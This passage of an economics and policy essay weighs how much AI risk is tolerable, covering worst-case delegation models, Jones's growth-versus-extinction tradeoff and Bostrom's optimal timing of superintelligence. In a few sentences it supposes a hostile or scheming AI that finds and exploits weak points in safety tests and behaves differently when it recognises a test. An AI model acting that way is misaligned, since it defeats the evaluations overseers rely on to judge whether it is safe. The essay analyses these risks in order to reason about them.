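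Suppose the designer instead supplies data that can identify patients who are certain to benefit, and that at least a third of the patients in any group the data can identify would benefit. The AI may treat one patient in six. An aligned AI now earns 1/6, while a hostile one can do no worse than −1/18. The score is 1/36, so delegation is now worthwhile.

When treatment usually fails, the best restriction lets the AI have data that identify the patients treatment would help, but only limited data about those it would harm. When treatment usually succeeds, the reverse holds. In the group above, delegation with unlimited data is worthwhile only if the weight on the worst case is below 50 per cent. With tight enough limits on the data, it can be worthwhile at any weight below 90 per cent. Capping the number of patients treated doesn't raise the 50 per cent threshold by itself, because every unit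 of best-case gain still comes with a unit of worst-case loss.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that the designer should rely on the AI first where the usual answer is least certain, because the AI can add most there. In their example, treatment helps 44 per cent of patients under 40, 70 per cent of those aged 40 to 75, and 10 per cent of those over 75. A designer who grows more worried about the worst case should stop using the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest group last.

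The worst case assumes both a hostile AI and data that happen to suit it perfectly, so the weight on that case isn't the probability of a misaligned motive. The method would also be hard to apply to alignment research. An AI that knows enough to find the weak points of a safety test probably knows enough to exploit them, and a capable system may work out what its designer has withheld.

### Growth against extinction

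These models assume the designer knows how bad the worst outcome is. When the possible loss is human extinction, the threshold depends mostly on how we value that loss. The Stanford economist Charles Jones examined this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year.

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. One more year of growth is worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption. The model values the loss from extinction at six years' consumption, so a 1 per cent risk is an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption, and using the AI is worthwhile at first. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected loss rises to 12 per cent, and people should not use the AI at all. Jones says he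 made up these risks for illustration.

As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further growth, so at some point they should stop using an AI that brings growth but risks extinction. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a total risk of one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

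The second model is closer to a single decision to delegate, because the whole risk comes at once. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

This is the break-even rule again. L is all the welfare that people would have had without AI, and B is what AI adds to it. Jones assumes that growth without AI would be 2 per cent a year, and he gets these limits on the risk of extinction:

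| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, unlimited wealth barely raises the limit, because an average American already has six sevenths of the welfare that any amount of consumption could provide. Longer lives raise the limit a great deal, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

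These limits also depend on how much the future counts. In Jones's main case, each later year counts for 2 per cent less than the one before, after allowing for births and deaths. The next table uses lower discount rates in his formula for unlimited consumption, with γ at 2 and no change in lifespans.

| Weight lost with each later year | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% |
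| 0.55% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 140,000 |

In the bottom row, people thousands of years from now count almost as much as people today, and extinction would prevent all of them from being born.

Giving the future more weight can also raise the limit. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 per cent in Jones's main case to 91 per cent in a case with much less discounting, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. But this assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If the same medical progress came 50 years later without AI, the limit in this version of the model would be about 22 per cent. Jones also mentions another alternative, delaying the use of AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk.

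### The interests of people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves future generations out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

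(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom's 97 per cent is the break-even point between launching immediately and never launching, though press and online discussion can easily mistake it for a risk he recommends. Most of his analysis concerns when to launch. Waiting allows safety work to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting then reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. In the model, 1 person in 40 dies that year, and four fifths of them would have survived the launch, a loss of 2 per cent of the population. Because the gain and the loss are so close, the best delay is only eight months.

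A fuller version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and gives extra years diminishing value:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay and risk at launch, starting from 20% | Best delay and risk at launch, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days, 20% | 32 years, 58% |
| 10% | 1.1 years, 18% | 12.5 years, 21% |
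| 50% | 2.3 years, 4% | 4.2 years, 4% |
| 90% | 1.2 years, 1.3% | 1.8 years, 1.3% |

If safety work makes reasonable progress, the risk at launch depends more on the speed of that progress than on how dangerous the system was initially. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers finish a system and can study it. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. He also argues for basing the launch date on test results instead of fixing it in advance. However, his model assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail each test, which may not be true of a scheming system that recognises tests.

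The death rate in the model is too high for the near term. A constant 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or roughly 1 person in 130. Most people's deaths are decades away, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. At the actual rate, the best wait in the simple version above would be 11 years instead of eight months, by which time the risk would have fallen from 20 to about 6 per cent. The correct figure is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still much longer than eight months.

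### What changes the tolerable figure

The same reasoning applies to someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. For them, deaths from old age don't count, and the downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. The table assumes that safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year.

| Cost of a year's delay | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 40 people now alive dies | 19% |
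| 1 in 130 people now alive dies | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from another cause | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from another cause | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 100 million chance, from asteroids alone | 1 in 10.5 million |

Starting from 20 per cent, reaching the bottom row would take about 140 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly weighs the risk of launching against the dangers of waiting, and its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk. The post concludes, worryingly, that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, presumably because such people would be tempted to launch a safer system sooner.

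The acceptable risk also depends on what would happen if the developer held back. If a careful company's AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, and a rival would otherwise launch one with a 10 per cent chance, the careful company should go ahead, however much it values the future. But if it could join an agreement that reduced the risk to 0.5 per cent, it should do that. Anthropic's cost-benefit test relies on a similar comparison, so any company could pass it by describing its rivals as reckless.

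Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. For example, work might move to the military or to secret programmes, computing power might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary halt might become permanent. These are good reasons to doubt that pausing is as safe as it looks, but he doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

These limits all concern the launch of a technology that might transform the world, and most delegations would bring only a small part of that benefit. Suppose that handing a company's safety research to an AI would bring a safe superintelligence forward by one month. About 5 million people die each month, or 1 in 1,600 of those now alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delegation is worthwhile for people now alive only if it raises the chance that everyone dies by less than about 1 in 1,600.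 With h at 0.855, the largest acceptable probability of a misaligned motive is about 1 in 1,400. Someone who accepts the 97 per cent calculation should still reject this delegation if the chance of a misaligned motive is 1 per cent.

### Objections

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes as someone whose own life is at stake. On Bostrom's analysis, older people should generally favour an earlier launch than younger people do, so Häggström is not simply defending the interests of his age group. He can't opt out of the risks of AI the way a heart patient can refuse an operation.

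Bostrom's surgery comparison suggests the reply that refusing to build superintelligence also affects people who never agreed to the refusal, including those who will die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. No choice will have everyone's consent, but the two choices aren't equivalent, because extinction is final and most people would survive a delay and could reconsider. A delay may also be final for a dying patient, so the decision belongs with a public authority that has to answer both to such patients and to the people whom building superintelligence would put at risk.

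Another objection is that adding up years of life leaves out most of what matters. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and predicted that people would quote it in support of going faster. The reply was that the interests of existing people are only one part of a plausible moral view, and that it helps to study one part at a time. That is a fair defence of the paper, which says that it supports no particular policy, but it does not justify using the 97 per cent figure as a limit.

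Adding up individual risks also makes a 10 per cent chance of extinction exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that agreeing with them would lower his limits. Even someone who gives future people only modest weight has reason to consider extinction worse, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild and have children.

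Giving future people nearly full weight causes the opposite problem. The acceptable risk can become so small that no safety case could demonstrate it, and almost any delay then seems justified. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if all possible future people count, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. Other extinction risks limit how much delay is justified, as the table above shows, but nobody knows their yearly probability to within a factor of ten. Someone who takes this view can therefore justify a threshold of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 by choosing a different estimate of the risk from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.
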